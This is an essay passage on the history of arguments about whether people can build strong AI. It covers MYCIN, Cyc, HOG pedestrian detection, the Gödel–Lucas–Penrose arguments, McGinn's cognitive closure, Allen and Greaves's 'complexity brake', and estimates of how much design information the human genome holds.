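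Even if Dreyfus was right about people, a program might match them by other means. In 1967 he lost a game of chess to a program by Richard Greenblatt. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with a largely hand-designed scoring formula and an enormous search. Neither program played the way a human master does. But chess has exact rules, and a program can receive the position without seeing the board. Dreyfus's argument is stronger for recognising a cup, because nobody can state the rules for doing that.

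In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a simple reason why nobody can: people know more than they can tell. A person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to say how. But Polanyi added that the police can help a witness convey a face by having them choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features, so people can sometimes pass on this kind of knowledge without describing it. Somebody who labels photographs for a learned network does much the same thing.

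Polanyi's point explains why people can say so little about how they see, but not why programs did so much worse at seeing than at checkers. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old remained beyond them, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless because evolution has been improving the machinery behind them for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it.

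This fits much of the record. Lighthill reported that the engineering needed for hand-eye coordination, at about the level an octopus can learn, had proved "repellingly formidable". The idea fits less well with translation and theorem proving, because their progress also disappointed him even though no animal had practised either for hundreds of millions of years.

Slow computers are another possible explanation for the failures. Moravec estimated that matching the human retina alone would take about a billion calculations per second, roughly a thousand times what most AI researchers had before the 1990s. Someone who found the right method for vision in 1966 could not have run it. Slow hardware may therefore have caused some of the failures that look like a lack of ingenuity, and it is hard to tell from the record which ones.

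### MYCIN and the shortage of rules

In medicine, specialists at least seemed to know the rules already. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. It eventually had about 500 rules. One was roughly that if the organism is gram-positive, round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with strength 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

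MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the rules that would support it, and asked the doctor for any facts it was missing. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, it combined them as

a + b × (1 − a)

so strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

In a blind evaluation published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments recommended for ten patients with meningitis. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of five Stanford faculty members. The sample was small, but a hand-written program performed at the level of experts on a task that takes people years to learn.

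Getting the rules was the hard part. Edward Feigenbaum, also at Stanford, called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. An engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran them on old cases, showed the specialist the mistakes, and added exceptions. Few of the rules for meningitis were useful for another disease, let alone another profession.

The specialists also left out whatever was too obvious to mention. MYCIN, for example, was not given the fact that a patient has to survive the treatment. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that, for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would have prescribed two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. That would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before the treatment finished.

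### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who left Stanford to work on this problem, decided that somebody would also have to enter the obvious facts that nobody prints, even in children's encyclopedias. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd started Cyc, a knowledge base for common sense. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what went into it, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

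Lenat had a good reason for not having a program learn these facts by reading. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who is meant. Lenat therefore planned to have people enter about a million facts by hand, after which the system would know enough to learn the rest from text. He expected that learning to begin in the mid-1990s.

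*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found things to enter. The staff took a sentence about a horse entering a barn while its head was still wet, and asked how a reader knows whose head it is. Readers know because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would generalise this to animals, then add that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal. Each rule held only by default, because of exceptions like the hydra.

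A well-chosen generalisation could save a huge amount of work. Writing a separate rule for each pair of 10,000 kinds of living things, such as one stating that a mouse is not a moose, would take something like a hundred million rules. Instead, the staff used the standard biological classification and a single rule that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

Cyc still suffered from the combinatorial explosion. Wolfram (2023) recalled in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat had at first seen the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Cyc's general-purpose reasoner was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. Its makers quietly switched it off around 2013 and noticed only that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. The system relied instead on more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners,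 such as one for balancing chemical equations.

Some of these came from human experts, who looked at Cyc's long chains of reasoning and explained how they avoided them. So experts can sometimes say what they know, which counts against the strongest reading of Dreyfus. But Lenat and Marcus conceded that English may not be able to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

The most thorough accounting of the project is Liu's 2025 obituary of it, *Cyc*. Liu put the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years, and found no evidence of general intelligence. Lenat and Marcus gave similar figures from Cycorp itself, tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years, but no cost. Liu's cost is at least plausible, because it works out at $100,000 per person-year, the same rate as the $60 million for 600 person-years that Stanford Magazine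 reported in about 2002.

These numbers are also evidence that the second stage never began. By 1995 the staff had entered about a million assertions in 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. The average over the whole project is 15,000. Human work per assertion therefore fell by about a third, but it should have fallen much further if Cyc had learned to read for itself. Counts of assertions are a crude measure because, as Lenat stressed, one good rule can replace millions of bad ones. But in 2023 he and Marcus still described the knowledge base as hand-written.

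Cyc had roughly 5 million assertions around 2011, after more than 25 years of work, according to a David Auerbach passage reprinted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*. Auerbach added that Lenat thought Cyc would need 100 million to reason like a person. At the average rate, the other 95 million would take more than 6,000 person-years, about twice Turing's guess for building a whole mind. Hiring more people would not have solved this, because Cycorp found that larger teams usually got less done in total.

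Cyc had some practical value. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credited it with techniques for handling context and for large-scale reasoning that most people have since used without knowing it. But Lenat wanted far more than useful database software. His particular design may have been at fault, and another team might have done better with the same 2,000 person-years, though no such team has appeared.

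### 3,780 numbers for a pedestrian

By the 2000s most vision researchers had stopped writing complete rules for recognising objects. Instead they designed features, which are measurements a program calculates from the pixels, and used training to set how much each one counted. One of the best-known features is the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005 for finding people in photographs.

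The idea is that edge directions reveal a person's outline even when clothes and lighting vary. To find an edge, the program compares the neighbours of each pixel. Suppose the pixel on the left has brightness 50 and the one on the right 90, while the one above has 60 and the one below 90. Brightness then rises by 40 from left to right and by 30 from top to bottom. The strength of the change is √(40² + 30²) = 50, and its direction is arctan(30/40), about 37°.

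Next, the program divides the window into small squares called cells and counts the edge directions in each. It has nine bins for directions, centred on 10°, 30°, 50° and so on up to 170°. Since 37° lies between two centres, the pixel's vote of 50 is split, with about 33 going to the 30° bin and 17 to the 50° bin. (The program also shares votes between neighbouring cells.)

Strong sunlight can double every edge strength in part of a picture. The program cancels this out by grouping cells into overlapping blocks and dividing each block's numbers by their overall size. Doubling all the numbers also doubles their overall size, so the result stays the same.

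Dalal and Triggs had to make a choice at every step:

| Step | What people chose | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 64 by 128 pixels | 8,192 pixels |
| Edges | compare pixels on either side, with no blurring first; in colour pictures, use the colour channel with the strongest change | a direction and strength for each pixel |
| Cells | 8 by 8 pixels; nine direction bins over 180°, ignoring which side of an edge is lighter; stronger edges get bigger votes | 8 × 16 = 128 cells with 9 numbers each |
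| Blocks | 2 by 2 cells, moving one cell at a time; pixels near the middle of a block count more | 7 × 15 = 105 blocks with 36 numbers each |
| Scaling | divide by overall size, cap each value at 0.2, divide again | 105 × 36 = 3,780 numbers |
| Classifier | a linear support vector machine | "person" or "no person" |

Only the last step involved learning. The classifier has one weight for each of the 3,780 numbers, plus a bias. Dalal and Triggs fitted those 3,781 values using 2,478 pictures of people (half of them mirror images) and a larger number of windows without people. They then ran the detector on photographs with nobody in them, added its false alarms to the training data, and trained it again.

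This has the same form as the machine that Minsky and Papert analysed in 1969, with fixed detectors feeding a single trained unit. People still had to design the detectors, and small design decisions greatly affected performance. With one false alarm allowed per 10,000 windows, the system found about 89% of the people. Blurring the picture first, which many researchers would have considered good practice, cut that to 80%. Leaving out the scaling step made performance 27% worse.

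The right choices also didn't always carry over to other objects. Ignoring which side of an edge is lighter helped with detecting people, who wear all sorts of colours, but Dalal and Triggs noted that this information is useful for recognising cars and motorbikes. Cells 6 to 8 pixels wide worked best, and they remarked that this happened to be about the width of a limb in their pictures. They found most of this out by trying alternatives and measuring the results. This took ingenuity, but much of it was trial and error that a training procedure might do faster.

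### The position in 2011

By 2011 the case for the ingenuity claim looked respectable. Forty-five years after the MIT summer project, detectors built on HOG still averaged only about 0.3 out of 1 on a standard test with twenty kinds of object. Cyc had not learned to read. Gradient descent through several layers had been widely known since 1986, yet the winners of the large ImageNet recognition contest in 2010 and 2011 still relied on hand-designed features. Someone who doubted the learning reply could fairly ask why training hadn't already outperformed hand design.

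But the method that failed was writing down how to see and what everybody knows, which people could not do at the scale required. Unless building strong AI requires writing those things down, that failure doesn't show that people can't build it, and the record gives little support for such a requirement. Samuel's program had found better coefficients than he could, and in HOG nobody had to work out the 3,781 values that combined the features. People still designed the features by hand, and by 2011 nobody had shown how well a network could do if it learned those too, from a million labelled photographs.

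## Arguments that people cannot understand minds well enough, 1951 to 2011

While engineers struggled to write down how people see and what they know, logicians and philosophers were asking whether people could understand minds at all. If people can't, a bigger staff and faster computers would not have made Cyc or the early vision programs succeed. But people have often made things they did not understand. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. So even if one of these arguments is right, people might still be able to build a mind without understanding it.

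### Gödel on minds and machines

On 26 December 1951, the logician Kurt Gödel lectured to the American Mathematical Society on what his incompleteness theorems imply for the human mind. The lecture appeared in print only in 1995, as *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*. According to Sieg (2020), in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, Gödel had claimed as early as 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians.

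Gödel's theorems are about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine could apply them. For every formal system, there is therefore a machine that prints every statement the system can prove. Gödel's first theorem is that if a formal system includes basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself, some statements about whole numbers are undecidable in it, meaning that it can neither prove nor disprove them. His second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, which mathematicians can encode as a statement about numbers.

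In the lecture he compared what a machine can prove with what an idealised human mathematician could ever prove. This person never makes a mistake and never runs out of time or paper. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, analyses the reasoning in detail, and its core is short:

1. Suppose some machine proves exactly what the idealised human can prove.
2. The human proves only truths, so the machine does too, and its system is consistent.
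3. "This system is consistent" is then a true statement of arithmetic.
4. The machine cannot prove that statement, so the human can never prove it either.

Gödel's disjunction is the claim that either no machine can match the idealised human, or some truths of arithmetic are forever beyond human proof. Gödel called it a "mathematically established fact". *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) objects that pure mathematics alone can't decide a question that isn't purely mathematical. Koellner proves the disjunction rigorously, but only from explicit assumptions about truth and provability. The weak point is probably the idealised human, because it is unclear whether everything such a person could ever prove is a definite collection.

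Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no mathematical truth is beyond it. But he didn't think he could prove either, and said that a proof would first require solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

J. R. Lucas was less cautious. Schwarz gives a short version of Lucas's argument in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*. Suppose that a person's mathematical beliefs, with everything that follows from them, match the output of some machine. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence that the machine can't prove. But the person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so they believe something that the machine can't prove, and the supposition must be false.

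The problem is the claim that a person can "see that the sentence is true", because Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. Fano and Graziani (2011) explain that someone who perceives with absolute certainty that a system is correct will also know that it is consistent. A person without that certainty can't conclude that the sentence is true, and nobody is likely to have it about a program as complicated as a brain.

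Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted in 2003), found another hidden assumption: that if a person is a machine, they can know which one. Their program might be too complicated for them to identify, and then they could never work out the sentence that is supposed to refute it. Lucas answered that he only had to refute whichever machine an opponent named. This answer works only if the opponent can name the right machine and Lucas can tell that it is consistent.

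In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, Shapiro (2006) states the surviving conclusion exactly. For any particular machine, if an idealised version of a person is that machine, the person cannot prove it with mathematical certainty. They could still have the complete listing of their own program and very good inductive evidence that it was theirs.

Shapiro adds that Gödel made essentially this point in 1951. Gödel went further in a remark that Hao Wang reported in *From Mathematics to Philosophy* (1974), saying that nothing proved so far rules out a machine that equals human mathematical intuition. He said people might even discover such a machine empirically, but they couldn't prove that it equaled their intuition or that all its theorems were correct.

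So Gödel, whose theorems opponents of AI cite most, allowed for the kind of machine a builder wants. Someone who found that machine could test it on thousands of new problems, as Nielsen did with his digit network, and engineers rarely have better evidence that what they build works.

Even if the first half of the disjunction is true, it is little obstacle to building strong AI. It concerns an idealised mathematician, whereas strong AI has to match real ones, who make mistakes and die. Everything that real mathematicians will ever prove fits on a finite list, and for any finite list there is a machine that prints it, though this doesn't help anyone find the machine. Koellner says explicitly that he is not discussing the performance of actual human minds, but people who cite Gödel against AI are often less careful about this distinction.

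Gödel also thought that if some truths are beyond human proof, mathematics can't be a human invention, since "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". This assumption is false of many things people create. For example, people invented the rules of chess, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. It is also false of learning machines, as Turing had recognised.

### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

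The next argument comes from biology rather than logic. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they will never solve. He later gave the example of a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it lacks the concept of a prime number and cannot acquire it. Humans are animals too, so presumably there are concepts they cannot acquire either.

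This is hard to object to as a general statement, but it is also hard to know which questions are mysteries, because a mystery looks just like an unsolved problem to the people working on it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, chemists and physicists were working out the composition of the sun from dark lines in its spectrum.

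The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to identify one of the mysteries and explain why it is one. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind M cognitively closed to a property P if "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P". Closure depends on the kind of mind, just as the properties an animal can perceive depend on its species. A property that is closed to a mind can still be real and natural.

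McGinn argued that people cannot understand the property of the brain that makes it conscious. People learn about their experiences through introspection, which shows them nothing of the brain, and they perceive the brain only as an object in space, without the experience in it. Scientists form new concepts about the brain by extending what they observe, and he thought this would only ever lead them to more properties of the same sort, not to the one that links the brain to experience.

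This argument is about consciousness and doesn't apply to ability. It depends on experience being invisible to an outside observer, whereas anyone who watches a checkers game can see whether the program plays well. Someone could still propose that humans are incapable of understanding the principle that makes brains intelligent, but they would need a new argument.

Such an argument would also have to show that producing a property requires grasping it. Termites build mounds with working ventilation, though they presumably cannot understand the theory of airflow. Natural selection took millions of years to produce this ability, so the example gives engineers little reason to expect quick results. But it does show that a builder can lack the concept of what it builds, provided that something else finds the procedure.

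McGinn's critics doubt that he established closure even for consciousness. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) takes him to be arguing for the strong claim that a true theory is inaccessible in principle. It distinguishes this from psychological closure, which means roughly that a theory doesn't make intuitive sense to people. Quantum mechanics illustrates the difference. Nobody can picture a particle passing through two slits at once, yet physicists have the theory and use it to predict the magnetism of the electron correctly to more than ten digits.

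People extend what they can grasp in other ways too. A thermal camera turns infrared light, which human eyes can't detect, into a visible picture. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of one kind of algebraic structure. The proof runs to thousands of journal pages, and very few people, if any, have ever held all of it in mind.

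These examples are strong evidence that science can go beyond the limits of one unaided brain, but weaker evidence that it has no limits. An instrument or an equation has to connect somewhere with a concept that people already have, and a defender of McGinn can say that this connection is missing for consciousness. There is much less reason to think it is missing for intelligence, because researchers can measure intelligence from outside, break it down into skills and build machines that have some of those skills.

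### Penrose on machines that learn

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Roger Penrose argued that no computer could match human mathematical understanding. He also considered machines that learn, which Lucas had barely discussed. If Penrose was right, a computer could not gain that understanding by learning either, so the learning reply fails.

In his version of Gödel's theorem, he numbers all the computations that take a single whole number as input, and writes C_q(n) for computation q applied to n. Some computations never stop. He supposes that A is a reliable test for these, meaning that whenever A stops on the pair (q, n), C_q(n) never stops.

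1. Give A the same number twice. The result A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is itself one of the numbered computations. Call it C_k(n).
2. Now let n be k. A(k, k) and C_k(k) are then the same computation.
3. If A(k, k) stopped, then C_k(k) would never stop. But they are the same computation, so this is impossible.
4. So A(k, k) never stops, and neither does C_k(k).

Anyone who knows that A is reliable now knows that C_k(k) runs forever, which A can't establish. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by any computational procedure they could know to be reliable.

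Benacerraf's answer seems available here too. Perhaps mathematicians follow a procedure that evolution and schooling have made too complicated for anyone to know. In reply, Penrose imagined engineers building robots that learn mathematics through artificial neural networks, teachers, rewards and even simulated evolution. Nobody might be able to understand what is inside a trained robot, but the engineers would know the training rules. Those rules are computational, and so is the environment if the engineers simulate it, so together they determine everything the robots will ever assert.

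In Penrose's argument, the robots put a star on every mathematical assertion they regard as unassailable. A machine could generate all the starred assertions by running the training rules, so Gödel's theorem applies to them. A robot that knows the rules and trusts its starred assertions can work out a statement that must be true but does not follow from them. It should regard this statement as unassailable and star it, which is a contradiction. So a robot could never accept the facts about how its makers had trained it. Penrose thought that humans could know those facts about their own robots, and concluded that nobody could train a robot to understand mathematics as people do.

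Penrose's argument would rule out building strong AI, even by people who have given up on understanding the result. He thought that training could not work in any amount of time, whereas the formal claims about learning that others made in the 2020s were that it would take too long.

The weak step in Penrose's argument is the robot's trust that its starred assertions are all true. Knowing how a system learned does not show that it is always right. Anyone can read Nielsen's digit program from start to finish, but the network it trains still makes mistakes. Penrose knew that learning machines make mistakes, and he argued that the engineers could filter out the errors among the starred assertions. But the contradiction arises only if the starred assertions contain no errors at all and the robot knows this.

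Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, separates two arguments in the book. He finds the second, which concerns what a reasoner can believe about its own workings, much more interesting, though critics had widely ignored it. His main reply is that a similar argument leads any mind, computational or not, into contradiction if it is certain that its own reasoning is sound. The assumption to give up is therefore that certainty, and a machine without it avoids the contradiction.

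People are not justified in that certainty either. In the 1890s Gottlob Frege tried to base arithmetic on axioms he took to be laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Frege was one of the best logicians who ever lived, and he would have starred those axioms as certain.

Other critics were less patient than Chalmers. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, began the title of his reply with the star Penrose used to mark claims as unassailable. Turing had arguably answered the whole argument in 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that if people expect a machine to be infallible, it can't also be intelligent. Gödel's theorems limit machines that never assert a falsehood, and nobody who trains a network expects it to be infallible in that way.

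### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later an institute for brain research, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people by about 2045. They argued that the science was very hard and gets harder as scientists go deeper, and they used no theorem or special concept of closure to support this.

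AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They see three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They expected all three to take far longer than Kurzweil did.

They called the main reason the "complexity brake". In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know", and that scientists then have to revise what they thought they understood. Progress depends on new ideas, which they attributed to "the unpredictable nature of human ingenuity and discovery", and faster chips don't make those ideas come sooner.

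This is close to the ingenuity claim, but Allen and Greaves were arguing about the pace and did not say "may never". They accepted that the rise in complexity will end one day, because the brain is a finite set of neurons that obey physical principles. A blog post from the same month, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), made the full ingenuity claim. Its author thought the problem should not be considered impossible, but that "a much smarter breed of human" would have to come first.

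The strength of the brake depends on how fast scientists' knowledge of the brain grows and how fast the total they need to know grows, and nobody has measured either rate. Suppose scientists understand 1% of what they need to know, and their knowledge grows by 5% a year. If the total stays fixed, they will finish in about 94 years. If their knowledge grows by 10% a year, they will need only about 48. But if discoveries reveal new complications, so that the total grows as fast as the knowledge, they will stay at 1%. These numbers are invented, and Allen and Greaves had no real ones. AI Impacts complained, fairly, that it is hard to tell from qualitative claims alone whether progress will be too slow to meet a particular date.

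Allen and Greaves had a better case against duplicating a brain. They argued that scanning its structure isn't enough, because a working model must also capture how the parts behave. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. Cannon saw no reason why scanners could not record how the parts behave too, and cited functional magnetic resonance imaging. But each point in such an image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

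Research on the worm *C. elegans* also favours Allen and Greaves. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Twenty-five years later, nobody had a simulation that behaved like a living worm. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how that changes with experience. This makes copying a brain without understanding it harder than it sounds, but not impossible, and better instruments may supply the missing information.

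Their argument is weakest against the third route, creating intelligence from scratch. According to *Existential risk from AI*, a page of extracts from the article, they held that people can't create the software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. They gave little support for this beyond AI's poor record up to then. They said the best medical programs contained an immense amount of knowledge about the human body but couldn't deduce that a tightrope walker has a good sense of balance. That was a fair description of hand-entered knowledge in 2011, but it doesn't show that somebody must understand how people make such deductions before a machine can make them.

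Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read his book, and argued from the size of the genome that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed. He also remarked that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions", which is more useful for the question of whether people can build strong AI. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* also thought that Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence.

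Allen and Greaves had compared the problem to simulating a bird in flight, for which a complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough. They were right about simulating a bird, but people who wanted to fly built aeroplanes instead. In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright found that the published figures for lift were unreliable, so they tested up to 200 small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel and used the results to design their next glider. The physicist Ludwig Prandtl published a good theory of how real wings produce lift in 1918, fifteen years after the first powered flight.

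The Wrights needed the wind tunnel but not that theory. The tunnel helped because a slightly better wing gave slightly more lift, so they learned something from each test about what to try next. They also knew a lot before they started, including that a wing should be curved.

Anyone who hopes to find strong AI without understanding it also needs a search that improves as it goes, because there are far too many possible programs to try blindly. Without such a search, Allen and Greaves could be wrong that building strong AI requires understanding minds and still be right that it is far off. Gradient descent is a search of this kind for the parameters of a network. By 2011 it had worked on digits and some other narrow tasks, but nobody knew whether it would work on a network large enough for anything like a human range of abilities. Evolution was the only search known to have found a design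 for a human-level mind, and it had taken billions of years.

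## The genome and evolution as evidence that a design can be found

Optimists drew two arguments from the evolution of the human brain, both prominent from about 2005 to 2015. One is that the human genome is fairly small, so the design of a brain can't be too big for people to handle. The other is that evolution found the design without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to find one too. The first argument mainly concerns whether people could write a design down, and the second concerns whether they could find it.

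### How much design a genome can hold

Kurzweil used the genome to argue that the brain's design is simpler than its wiring suggests. The biologist PZ Myers quoted his calculation to attack it in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010). The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome takes up 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Kurzweil thought lossless compression would reduce this to about 50 million bytes, and that half of the result concerned the brain. He equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code.

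The compression step looks wrong, because existing programs shrink human DNA by only about a fifth without losing information. But comparisons among mammals suggest that evolution has preserved only about a tenth of the human genome, so most of it may do very little. Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes may therefore be roughly right, but for a different reason.

Nielsen laid out his own count more carefully in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He started from the differences between people and chimpanzees:

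1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs.
2. At two bits each, that is 250 million bits.
3. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain. Nielsen assumed half, or 125 million bits.
4. English text carries about one bit per letter, so 125 million bits are worth 125 million letters, or 25 million words. That is about 30 times the length of the King James Bible.

Describing the brain's wiring takes far more information than the genes hold. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and if each takes ten 64-bit numbers to describe, the full description takes 64 quadrillion bits. Nielsen gives about 70 quadrillion, roughly half a billion times his figure for the genes. So the genome can't list the connections and can only contain an architecture and some principles, which are enough for a healthy child in a reasonable environment to grow up intelligent.

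The weak point is the chimpanzee. Nielsen's count leaves out everything the two species share, including how to make a neuron and how to lay out a cortex, and an engineer doesn't have a chimpanzee to start from. He admitted that the key to intelligence might lie in the shared part, though he guessed otherwise. Counting the whole genome avoids the assumption:

| What to count | Bits | Same amount of English | How many times larger the wiring is |
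|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's human–chimpanzee brain difference | 125 million | 25 million words | 560 million |
| Kurzweil's compressed brain half | 200 million | 40 million words | 350 million |
| The whole genome, uncompressed | 6 billion | 1.2 billion words | 12 million |

The last line is a large overestimate, since it includes the design of other organs, such as the liver. Even so, one person reading eight hours a day could read 1.2 billion words in about 27 years. Turing's sixty programmers would need about 270 years to write 6 billion bits, and less than six years to write 125 million. Large organisations already write on this scale. In 2015 Google reported having about 2 billion lines of code, which is much more text than a genome.

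The genome is good evidence against the idea that a mind contains too much detail for people to write down. It holds only what a newborn starts with, whereas Lenat's staff, who never finished Cyc, were trying to enter what an adult knows.

### One principle or many

A design can be short enough to write down and still be too tangled to understand. Nielsen asked whether a few simple principles might lie behind the design. The best evidence he found for this came from ferrets. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported rewiring the brains of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex then developed orientation columns, small groups of neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle and are normally found in the visual cortex. Their layout was messier than in a normal visual cortex but clearly similar. The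 ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights from different directions.

One piece of cortex can apparently learn to do another's job, so the genome may not need separate designs for seeing and hearing. Nielsen warned against reading too much into this, because the tests checked only very crude vision. The experiment is also weaker evidence about reasoning or language, because it moved a signal from one sense to another and ferrets have little of either ability.

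Minsky held the opposite view. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described intelligence as the work of many simple processes of very different kinds, and wrote that "the trick is that there is no trick." He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, which take part in different mental activities. Psychologists have also found complex behaviours, such as music, dance and the use of verbs, in every known culture, which suggests that people are born with a lot of specialised machinery.

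Nielsen was not persuaded by Minsky's view that brain regions work by unrelated mechanisms. Comets and planets move very differently, yet a single force explains both, so brain regions that differ on the surface might also share a principle. This analogy shows only that Minsky could be wrong, but even if he was right, the genome limits how much variety there can be. If 125 million bits are divided among 300 regions, each gets the equivalent of about 80,000 words, the length of an ordinary book. Reverse-engineering a few hundred books of unrelated mechanisms would be laborious, but specialists could divide the work.

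Nielsen leaned towards believing in a simple algorithm for AI, though he admitted that his main reason was that optimists try more things and so discover more. That is a reason to look for one, but it isn't evidence that one exists. But he did not believe that anyone would ever find a very short program for AI, of up to about a thousand lines, or a network that is very easy to describe.

Nielsen closed with a story about the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who sat silently through an unruly debate about AI in the 1980s until somebody asked his opinion. Schwartz said that some of the developments might "lie one hundred Nobel prizes away". The Nobel committees award three science prizes a year, so a hundred is about 33 years' worth of the best ideas in physics, chemistry and medicine. Nielsen thought this a perfect answer. It puts AI a long way off but implies that people can have the missing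 ideas.

### Whether a genome is a program

Myers rejected Kurzweil's starting point, arguing that the genome is data and that the real program is the development of the whole organism, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a brain protein of 184 amino acids, which he estimated Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps to switch on one group of proteins and switch off another. Biologists learned this from experiments because they could not infer it from the sequence.

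Myers also complained that nobody could yet predict how a protein folds. AlphaFold, a learned network from the AI company DeepMind, largely solved that problem in 2020. But he correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to put an unknown sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of what the protein does.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome and had been replying to people who thought the software would take trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, responded that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it, just as the number of transistors in an Intel chip does not show that Microsoft Word is simple.

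Myers was right about seeds in general, but his comparison also helps the other side. Much of what a brain contains that is not in the genome comes from chance and experience. Myers noted that every neuron of a common type is unique, and that the genome does not specify the differences. Experience is the equivalent of Word in his comparison. Nobody has to write down what chance supplies or, if a machine can learn, what experience supplies.

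That leaves the cell, which reads the genome. How short a description is depends on what reads it, and computer scientists have a precise version of this. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes machine A produce x, and K_B(x) the same for machine B. For any two general-purpose computers,

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes B imitate A. The constant c is the same for every x. As a rough analogy, treat a fertilised egg as machine A and an ordinary computer as machine B. The genome is then a short program for the egg, and c is the length of a program that simulates the egg and its chemistry. That might not be very long, since the laws of chemistry are compact, but it would run impossibly slowly. Biologists have had nearly the full text of the human genome since 2003, and nobody can build a mind from it.

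The genome count shows that a short design exists for a machine that people can't imitate. A design for computers could be shorter because it wouldn't have to include instructions for growing the machine out of proteins, though the genome doesn't prove that it would be.

### The genomic bottleneck

Neuroscientists later began studying the mismatch between genes and wiring. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimated how many bits it would take to list only which neurons connect. Picking one target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is roughly 10^11. With 10^14 connections, the full list takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. He called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck".

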